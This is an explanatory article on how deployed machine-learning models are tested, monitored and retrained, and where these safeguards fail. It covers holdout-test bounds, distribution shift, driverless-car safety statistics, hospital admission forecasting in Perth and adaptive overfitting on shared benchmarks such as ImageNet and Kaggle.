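# Retraining and holdout testing as the safeguard for deployed machine learning, and where they fail

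## How deployed models are tested and updated, and why guarantees are rare

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out rules. To catch fraudulent payments, for example, a bank collects past payments labeled as fraud or genuine, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match most of the labels. The bank then deploys the model, which means running it on new payments whose labels nobody knows yet. Matching the old labels closely does not ensure that the model will classify new payments accurately.

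Engineers handle uncertainty about how a deployed model will behave mainly by measuring. They estimate the model's error on a holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of training and used only for this purpose. They release the model to a few users first and watch it. When its performance drops, they retrain it on newer data and replace the old version. They seldom have a guarantee, meaning a proof before use of how the model will behave under stated assumptions. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, contrast machine learning with bridge building and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to reason about failures in advance. They write that machine learning "fundamentally lacks a framework" for doing so.

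The holdout test is about as old as the field. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) credits the first formal study of it to Highleyman, who worked on machine reading of handwritten characters at Bell Labs around 1960. It has since become the way researchers judge one another's work. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method is now justified largely by whether it beats the best previous score on a shared test.

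### From training data to rollback

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, each responsible for a model in production (live use). The interviews were 45- to 75-minute video calls in 2021 and 2022. Six engineers worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at companies with 100 to 1,000, and six at larger ones. Their models served advertising, banking, self-driving cars and customer support, among other uses. The researchers found the first interviewees through their own contacts, mostly on the US West Coast, then advertised in online communities to widen the sample. The study is good evidence of what such engineers do and why. It does not measure how often their methods catch a bad model, and the interviews predate most products built on large language models.

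In the companies studied, the cycle starts with automatic jobs that collect and clean new data on a schedule, often daily. In many cases, the same jobs also retrain the model. People often have to label the data, and several engineers reported that labellers disagreed, which makes the data worse unless someone settles the disputes.

The next step is the holdout test. Ten of the 18 engineers described adding live failures to their holdout set, which textbooks keep fixed, so that a new version could not repeat an old mistake unnoticed. At one language-processing company, three people reviewed a queue of failed predictions every week, and analysts then collected more cases like them. These additions make the test better at catching known faults, but the test set is no longer a random sample of what users send, so the model's error on it no longer estimates the error that users encounter.

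A model that passes goes out in stages. Ten engineers described staged releases, usually with one to four stages before everyone gets the new version. An early stage may involve no customers. One team had a sandbox where staff could pose as rude customers to see whether the company's chatbot would swear back. Later stages are live tests, which try the new model on real users or traffic, usually starting with a small share. An A/B test is a live test that compares the new model with the old one on separate groups of users. One company that makes website-building software released a change to everyone only if the trial showed a statistically significant rise in the share of people who subscribed. Most of the process was automatic, but engineers looked at the results themselves before moving a model to the next stage.

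The study's title is a slightly stronger version of a remark by an engineer at a large cloud-computing company, who said that the team lacked "a good idea of how the model is going to behave" in production until it was there. The engineer was explaining why the company released models in stages. The offline test weeds out plainly bad models, and the engineers expected to learn the rest from a small group of customers before a model could harm the larger group.

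After release, engineers monitor the model. Ideally they would compare its predictions with the correct answers, but these often arrive late. One engineer in finance said that feedback lagged by at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Teams therefore monitor substitutes, such as whether each input lies within its usual range and how many values are missing. One engineer described a dataset that should cover 50 US states and suddenly covers 40. Such checks raise many false alarms. An engineer working on recommender systems estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Tired staff sometimes silenced alerts and so risked missing a real decline. Some faults trigger no alert. One engineer recalled a change that swapped two variables; training accuracy stayed high, and a colleague noticed the error only by reading the code.

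Retraining is the routine remedy. The interviewees' teams retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months, and no interviewee reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One interviewee described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another's team retrained daily because that was the simplest schedule to run and meant a model could be out of date for a day at most. A third team started a new training job as soon as the previous one finished, which was every three or four hours.

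When a fault needs a faster fix, engineers patch or roll back. Five engineers kept an older or simpler model as a fallback. Others added hand-written rules. When a model failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings, engineers added a rule that matched similar strings, because relabelling the training data would have taken too long. These rules accumulate, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved.

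Each step after the holdout test works by exposing some people to the model's errors. That is acceptable in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of errors does no serious or lasting harm and engineers can correct errors after they occur. A rollback restores the old model but does not undo a collision or the harm from a wrongly refused loan.

### What a holdout test proves

The holdout test does come with a theorem, and a fairly strong one. Take a model that somebody chose without sight of the holdout set, and let the set contain *n* independent examples. Write *R* for the model's true error rate, meaning the share of mistakes it would make on an endless supply of examples from the same source, and *R̂* for the share of mistakes on the holdout set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, gives

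P(|*R̂* − *R*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. If a model errs on 6% of a holdout set that size, its true error rate is between about 4.6% and 7.4%, at 95% confidence.

The formula does not include the number of parameters or the training method, so a developer can test a model that nobody understands and get the same margin as for a simple one. But because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, narrowing it from 1.4 points to 0.1 takes about 1.8 million examples. Small live samples give wide margins. One company in the interview study hired freelancers to label about 20 new data points a day. If those examples are independent, one day's labels give a margin of 30 points. A month of them might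 be enough to detect a collapse, but not a modest decline.

The result depends on the assumptions that future data will come from the same source as the holdout set and that the developer did not choose the model by looking at the test. The second assumption becomes less safe when developers try many models on one test set and keep the one that scores best. Developers less often control whether the first assumption holds. Hardt and Recht say that good performance on a holdout set means doing well on more data from that source, and that there is no general reason to expect the same on data from anywhere else.

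A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians sort these shifts by which part of the data changes. Here, *x* is the input and *y* is the correct label.

- In covariate shift the inputs change, while the probability of each label given the input, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A hospital's pneumonia detector starts to receive X-rays of older patients.
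- In label shift the labels become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each label, P(*x*|*y*), look as they did. A winter outbreak doubles the share of patients with pneumonia.
- In concept drift P(*y*|*x*) itself changes, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. A form of words that was harmless in last year's email has become the usual opening of a fraud.

A monitoring team can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but it can't detect pure concept drift until new labels arrive. If the labels take two weeks, the model will make wrong predictions for two weeks before the team can detect the drift. Several kinds of drift can also occur together, and a fault in the data pipeline can look like any of them.

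Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model that researchers trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays at one hospital. It performed well on held-out images from that hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The original test was a valid measure of performance at the first hospital, but not at others. Retraining on local data is a natural response, but it comes after the shift and helps only if the coming weeks resemble the recent ones. A deployed model can also change the data it later receives, an effect known as feedback. In that case, deployment itself breaks the assumption that the test data and future data come from the same source.

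### Why stronger guarantees are scarce

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a model's training data, because training used those same examples to choose the model. Proving that a model will work without a holdout set therefore usually requires a bound that holds simultaneously for every model training could have produced. If there are *N* possible models, the margin grows to roughly √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

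For large networks, this margin is too wide to be useful. One of Hardt and Recht's examples is an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark. With 32 bits per parameter, *N* is 2 to the power of about 53 million, and the margin is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is correct but rules nothing out. The network actually classified all its training images and 89% of the test images correctly, a gap of 11 points.

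Better counting does not fully solve the problem, because networks of this kind can also fit training images with random labels. Their accuracy on new images is then no better than the 10% expected from guessing, which leaves a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy. A worst-case bound that depends only on what the network can represent must allow for this case, so it cannot guarantee a gap as small as 11 points. A tighter bound has to use information about the training method or the data.

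Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained model changes when one training example changes. Hardt and Recht prove that the average of this sensitivity equals the expected gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. For one class of problems, they derive a ceiling on the gap of 4*L*²/(μ*n*), which doesn't depend on the size of the model. Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* limits how steeply the loss (the penalty for errors) can change as the parameters change, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. But the proof requires μ to be positive everywhere, so that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Certain simple models meet this condition, but deep networks do not. A holdout set of 10,000 examples gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for any model, which largely explains why engineers rely on holdout testing.

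Even a tight bound would cover only the error that somebody had defined, and for many products nobody can write down the desired behaviour in full. An engineer responsible for a customer-support chatbot told Shankar and colleagues that the model would answer questions about opening hours with a time it had no way of knowing, so the team added a filter that blocked any suggested reply containing a time. The team kept finding new filters to add by provoking bad replies in the sandbox and by reading the model's suggestions in early stages of release. They added the requirement not to invent opening hours to the specification only after the model had broken it. Other engineers said that accuracy was the wrong target and that they judged models by subscriptions, clicks or revenue. Nobody can prove in advance that a model will raise subscriptions, because that depends on the customers.

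A theorem also needs premises about the data the model will meet after deployment, but Saria and Subbaswamy point out that the place of deployment may be unspecified or may not exist yet. They propose that developers draw a diagram of how the data arise, mark the parts that could change, and train a model whose predictions do not depend on the marked parts. This can protect against the shifts developers marked, but not against those nobody thought of. Similarly, formal proofs about networks are feasible where engineers can state the inputs and the rules exactly, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Saria and Subbaswamy also describe maintenance as largely an open area, including how to update a model safely, since retraining can make a model forget what it did well before.

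### Rare errors and driverless cars

A holdout test needs many trials to rule out rare, grave errors. If a system fails with probability ε on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). This chance is below 5% whenever ε exceeds ln 20 / *n*, or about 3/*n*. So zero failures in *n* trials supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100 failures a day in a system used a million times daily.

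*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. The report also calculates the distance needed when some failures occur.

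| What the test drive has to show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Testing injury rates takes fewer miles than testing death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. Small improvements take much more driving to establish than large ones, and a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The study concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and it recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

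Ten years later, Waymo's driverless taxi service has driven nearly the distance in the table's first row. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of more than 1,000), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

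With counts this large, chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference in injuries. The comparison does depend on Waymo's judgements about the benchmark. Waymo leaves out freeways, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. In an outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Both results cover only some driving conditions. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so a winter in Minneapolis would be a distribution shift.

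Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only within broader categories. At the 2013 American rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without one, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach the usual standard of proof. Waymo also offers evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the simulator is. Human drivers also caused the original crashes, so the reconstructions would not include a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

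The mileage total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The 3/*n* rule assumes a fixed failure rate, but each update replaces the model that drove the earlier miles. Waymo pools its releases deliberately, because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. If the current version had driven 10 million miles, it would be expected to have 7 injury crashes at the rates Waymo reports, compared with 38 for the benchmark, and that difference is large enough to detect. For deaths, 10 million miles without one would give an upper bound of only 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Even at 5 million miles a week, a version would have to stay unchanged for more than a year to drive the 275 million miles needed to lower that bound to the human rate.

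Miles driven on older releases are still useful evidence, since a new release usually shares most of its design with the last one. However, they support a claim about how the company builds and checks its releases, rather than about the safety of the latest one. If an update last week introduced a rare and deadly fault, the figures for 271 million miles would barely change. Waymo makes a similar distinction. It uses separate tests before deployment to decide whether a release is ready, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether those tests are reliable.

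## Where regular retraining works: forecasting emergency-department admissions

Each patient admitted from an emergency department needs a bed, so bed managers want to know early how many beds they will need that day. The earliest useful data come from triage, when a nurse records the patient's main complaint and assigns a level of urgency. A model can use these data, along with details such as age, arrival time and past visits, to estimate each patient's probability of admission. The sum of these probabilities is the forecast number of beds. For example, three patients with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds.

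The hospital learns within hours whether a patient goes home or to a ward, and it routinely records the outcome. Engineers can therefore use recent outcomes to check and retrain the model without paying anyone to label data.

### Two simulations in Perth

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. About one visit in five ended in admission. The researchers used the first year for training and validation, then moved through the next five years in order, scoring each model only on visits later than its training data. They compared a model that was never retrained with nine retraining schedules, from weekly to once every three years. Six of the ten results show the pattern.

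| Retraining schedule | AUROC | Bed error (beds per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bed error is the gap between the forecast and actual number of admissions. There were about 38 admissions a day on average. The model retrained every three years ranked patients as well as the one retrained weekly, but its bed error was more than twice as large. AUROC can stay the same when bed error grows because it depends only on the order of the patients. If every probability is five percentage points too low, the order doesn't change, but with 187 visits a day the forecast is about nine beds short.

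Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, deteriorated most. The Brier score partly measures it. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of admission and *y* is 1 if the child was admitted and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. It was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 for the fixed model. Predicting the average admission rate for every child would score about 0.161. The difference between the two models is modest, partly because the Brier score also rewards separating likely from unlikely admissions, which the fixed model still did fairly well.

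Expected calibration error isolates the other part. Researchers compute it by grouping predictions of similar size, comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its patients whom the hospital admitted, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on larger groups. Weekly retraining cut this error from 5.2 percentage points to 3.1. Small gaps in the same direction add up, and after 2022 the fixed model persistently predicted too few admissions. Its bed error grew from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while the weekly model's fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

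The reported bed errors probably understate the error a manager would see on a single day. The published definition uses the absolute error for each day, but the figures look too small for that. If patients' outcomes are roughly independent, even a well-calibrated forecast for 187 visits would miss by about 3.7 beds a day on average through chance alone, yet the weekly model's reported error for April to June 2024 was only 1.3 beds. Overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out in the averaging. If so, the figure measures lasting bias better than daily accuracy.

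Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, ran a similar exercise at a medium-sized Perth hospital that treats adults and children. They trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The fixed model had an average AUROC of 0.875 and an average bed error of 7.4. With half-yearly retraining, the AUROC was 0.893 and the bed error 4.0. With quarterly retraining, they were 0.892 and 4.5.

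The fixed model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. Its worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major Covid-19 wave. Retraining only reduced the deterioration, and the retrained models' bed errors still rose over the six years, even as their AUROC improved.

Retraining every quarter was not measurably better than retraining every six months. In the quarters when only the quarterly model had fresh data, the estimated difference was 0.12 beds a day, and the 95% interval excluded a gain or loss of much more than 0.7. The training method probably explains much of this. Each retraining used every visit since 2016, about 436,000 by the start of 2022, so one more quarter made up only about 4% of the training data. The researchers note that this leaves recent changes underrepresented, and they suggest trying shorter training windows. The result is therefore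 weak evidence about how often to retrain a model that learns mainly from recent patients.

### How often models decline and how often to retrain them

A widely quoted figure suggests that models normally get worse if they are not retrained. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four common types of model with 32 datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. For each combination they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and divided its error on that data by its error at the start.

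The 91% does not estimate how many deployed models decline, because 26 of the 32 datasets concern flight delays at American airports or the share prices of large companies. The paper also gives no cut-off for degradation, so the figure combines slight declines with severe ones. Some models stayed accurate for years, and on one dataset a linear model held steady while a neural network began to fail after a year. The experiment also did not measure how much retraining would have helped. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats decline in tools for reading tissue samples as a risk to monitor, and retraining as one option once staff have found the cause.

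Even when decline varies this much, retraining on a regular schedule can work better than retraining only when an alarm goes off. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two in simulated data streams, allowing each policy a fixed number of retrainings. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, a regular schedule beat both error-rate alarms and a statistical change detector when the data changed suddenly or gradually. The alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between two patterns. Error-rate alarms often used up their retrainings on noise before the real change came, and the change detector tended to miss gradual change. Dasari also examined a card-fraud dataset in which 190 of 428 input variables had shifted, yet accuracy did not fall consistently, so an alarm on the inputs would have prompted retraining for little benefit. These experiments used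 a simple linear model and assumed that correct labels arrived at once, as they nearly do in an emergency department.

The best retraining interval depends on costs as well as drift. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) defines the total cost as the number of retrainings times the cost of each, plus the number of errors times the cost of each. At the children's hospital, a full retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors. Monthly retraining used a quarter of the computing of weekly retraining, with no significant difference in bed error. The trade-off is different in retail, where *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) puts the best interval at three to four weeks on one sales dataset and eight to ten on another. Forecasts that included a range of uncertainty needed retraining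 about twice as often.

### Four conditions for retraining

The results from Perth rest on four features of the task.

Outcomes arrive soon, and the hospital records them accurately. At 187 visits a day, the children's hospital gains about 1,300 labelled cases a week. If the visits are independent, then by Hoeffding's inequality a week's cases are enough to measure an error rate to within 3.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a month's cases narrow the margin to 1.8. Many medical predictions lack such a steady supply of outcomes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They judged it impractical to wait for those outcomes before updating the model, so they built a detector that looks for shifts without them. When recent outcomes are few,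 retraining can make a model less reliable. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that when the ranking of risks was stable but current outcomes were scarce, correcting the overall level of predicted risk worked better than refitting the whole score.

Conditions at the hospital also change more slowly than the model is retrained. A lasting change in who comes to hospital, or in whom doctors admit, will soon be reflected in most of a month's new data. But a surge that ends within two weeks may be over before the model has been retrained on it. The weekly model at the children's hospital had its worst quarter in July to September 2021, when daily visits varied most and its bed error averaged 5.0. Across the study, its error correlated with the variability of visit numbers at 0.77.

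In both simulations, the predictions could not alter the outcomes, because the researchers ran their models on old records and nobody acted on the forecasts. Where people do act, as when doctors use a risk score to prevent admissions, the next training set contains the results of their actions. The simulations therefore show that retraining can keep a forecast accurate, but not that the forecast would stay accurate once managers relied on it, or that it would free a bed or shorten a wait. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that evidence for automated retraining in the wider field also comes largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data.

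Some evidence comes from live use at a London hospital, where a system described by King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* emails forecasts to bed planners four times a day. On test data from before the pandemic, its eight-hour forecasts were out by 4.0 admissions on average, against 6.5 for the hospital's usual rolling average. For the Covid period, the researchers trained new models and used the previous six weeks of data to estimate how long patients take to reach a ward. The average error was then 4.2, against 4.9 for the rolling average. They later retrained the live system on data from November 2020 onwards because a new same-day care service had changed how the department worked. This shows that a hospital can run and repair such a system, but King and colleagues say its benefits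 are hard to separate from those of other changes at the hospital.

Finally, errors do little harm if the hospital uses the model only to plan how many beds it needs. A forecast that is two beds out may leave a bed empty or a patient waiting, and a doctor still decides whom to admit. The weekly model would be a poor way to decide which child gets a bed, although its probabilities add up to a useful total. At its cut-off for a yes-or-no prediction, it identified only 45% of the children whom the hospital went on to admit. Persistent errors also do more harm than occasional ones. A hospital that planned for ten beds too few every day would soon have a crowded emergency department, so somebody has to notice the bias and correct it within weeks.

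### What a guarantee would add

An engineer who meets these conditions gains little from a guarantee, because proving it would require a reliable assumption about future patients and admission practice, which nobody could have supplied in 2019. Even the direction of the error was hard to foresee. The fixed model at the children's hospital came to predict too few admissions. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* that their Montreal model, trained on visits from 2015 to 2020, predicted too many when tested on visits from 2022. They think the hospitals had become stricter about admission because beds were short.

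The Montreal study also shows why the test data should come after the training data. When the researchers drew the test set at random from all eight years, the AUROC was 0.861, and testing on 2022 alone lowered it only to 0.853. But log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, rose from 0.38 to 0.45. Dave and colleagues prefer the random test because it gives a balanced picture of the whole period, but the chronological test is closer to the task facing a hospital that is deciding whether to use a model next year.

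Theory offers little help even with the narrower question of when to retrain. Regol and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many retrainings are worthwhile, but it depends on how much a model's performance can change from one training set to the next. They call general bounds on that change "too loose to be helpful" and forecast performance from past results instead. A hospital that learns outcomes promptly can measure the change directly by training a new model and comparing it with the old one on the latest visits. If the old model has drifted, the hospital will have had a few weeks of somewhat inaccurate bed counts. A theoretical guarantee could prevent at most those errors, and the hospital would still have to check each month that its assumptions held.

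## Test sets that many developers reuse: ImageNet, Kaggle and language-model leaderboards

Developers respond to test results, whereas the patients in Perth did not change when researchers tested a model on their records. A benchmark consists of a holdout set that many groups share, usually called a test set, and a rule for scoring models on it. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has long been the standard benchmark for image classifiers, and researchers have published hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, ranks teams on a public leaderboard by their best score so far. In both cases, developers see how one model scored before they build the next.

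### How repeated testing wears out a test set

Suppose a model scores 94.0% on a set of test images, and its developer keeps a new setting that raises the score to 94.3%. Part of the gain may be real, but part may be luck, because the setting happens to suit a few of those images. If the developer builds on whichever version scores best for many rounds, the model comes to depend on the test set even though it never trained on the test images. Researchers call the resulting gap between test score and true accuracy adaptive overfitting.

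Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 1.4 percentage points for one model and 10,000 test examples. For *k* models that the developer fixes before seeing any score, the bound is *k* times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it as

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*n*ε²).

For *k* = 1,000 models tested on *n* = 10,000 examples, the 95% margin of error is √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or 2.3 percentage points. This is less than one point wider than the margin for a single model, because the error is of order √((log *k*)/*n*) and the logarithm grows slowly.

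This argument fails once the developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count the models that the developer could then reach. A score on *n* examples can take *n* + 1 values, so a developer who follows a fixed rule could arrive at any of (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) models by round *k*, depending on the earlier scores. A bound has to cover all of them, so log *k* in the formula becomes roughly *k* log *n*. The error is then of order √(*k*/*n*), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For the same 10,000 examples and 1,000 models, that is √0.1, or about 32 percentage points.

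A simple attack shows that the danger is real. Take a test set with two equally common classes and secret labels.

1. Submit *k* lists of random labels.
2. Look at the scores. About half the lists will beat 50% by luck.
3. Discard the others.
4. Submit a final list that gives each example the label most of the remaining lists gave it.

With 10,000 examples, the lists that beat 50% score about 50.4% on average. Each therefore contains a little information about these particular labels, and the majority vote combines it. The final list should score about 57% on the test set after 1,000 random submissions and about 71% after 10,000, but still only about 50% on any other data. Picking the best of the 1,000 random lists would give only about 51.6%. For moderate *k*, the attack gains about 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*), which grows at the same rate as the adaptive bound but has a smaller constant.

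An honest analyst can make much the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout set. A classifier built from the 500 strongest scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Checking the variables against the holdout set, even as a precaution, made it part of building the model, so it could no longer serve as an independent test.

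### Two ways to limit what a score reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout. The developer can use the training data in any way but can check models against the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
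3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Because of the noise, replacing any single holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the developer from gradually learning the quirks of individual examples. In theory, the number of models the algorithm can check grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than *n*².

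In the simulation, the algorithm stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. When the researchers planted a weak real signal in 20 of the variables, the analyst still found a good classifier. But they used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires. Because the constants in their theorem are large, keeping 1,000 answers within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, takes about 1.7 million holdout examples. The simulation had 10,000, so its success is experimental evidence that the theorem does not explain.

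Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, which only need to show the best result so far. The organiser first chooses a margin, η.

1. The organiser computes the error of a new submission on the test set.
2. If the error is lower than the best published error by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise the organiser shows the old best again.

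Developers now learn almost nothing from most random submissions. Because an error rate lies between 0 and 1, the published best score can improve only about 1/η times, so the leaderboard's whole history can be described briefly. This greatly reduces how many different models a developer could produce by responding to it. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of order ((log *kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). For *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 1,000 this is about 12 percentage points, and for a million submissions it is about 13. With a million submissions, √(*k*/*n*) is 10, or 1,000 points, which is uninformative as a bound because the error cannot exceed 100 points.

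A fixed margin is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. It requires a new submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They simulated the random-label attack with a public score computed from 4,000 labels. Kaggle's usual leaderboard gave the final submission a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was off by no more than chance would explain for the best of *k* random lists.

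They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder changed the rankings very little, and the differences were not statistically significant. The replay shows that using the Ladder does little harm, but not that the contest needed it, since the contest had shown little overfitting. Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

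### New test sets and old contests

Most benchmarks have neither protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore set out to measure how much damage a decade of reuse had done. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original instructions as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, at around the same time as the old ones, and paid crowd workers to check them. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from.

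Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's from 98.4% to 95.5%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest had to come from adaptive overfitting or from a distribution shift between the old and new images.

To separate these causes, the researchers compared models from different years. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so adaptive overfitting would have made their accuracy drop more on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

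Those slopes slightly overstate the case, because a model near 100% has less room to fall. The researchers' data fit a straight line better on a probit scale, which accounts for that ceiling by converting each accuracy into standard deviations of a bell curve. On this scale, the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models both fell by about 0.45. On ImageNet, the strongest fell by 0.36 and the weakest by 0.32. The newer models therefore held up about as well as the old ones, which is still far from what heavy overfitting would produce.

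The scores also depended on how the researchers selected images. They recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph belonged to its category, and used it to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. With average agreement of 73%, close to the original's 71%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. With 85% agreement it was 3.2 points lower, and with 93% it was 2.1 points higher. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, so a small difference in selection can explain a large drop. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

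Kaggle contests allow a cleaner test of overfitting. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows teams their scores on the public part, and uses the private part to decide the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a systematic gap between the public and private scores would be evidence of overfitting, even if every team overfitted equally. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

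They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores agreed closely across submissions. In that one, the organisers had not split the data into two comparable parts. Two more contests had large gaps between public and private scores among the top 10% of submissions. One had only 90 public test examples, and the other used brain recordings from just seven people.

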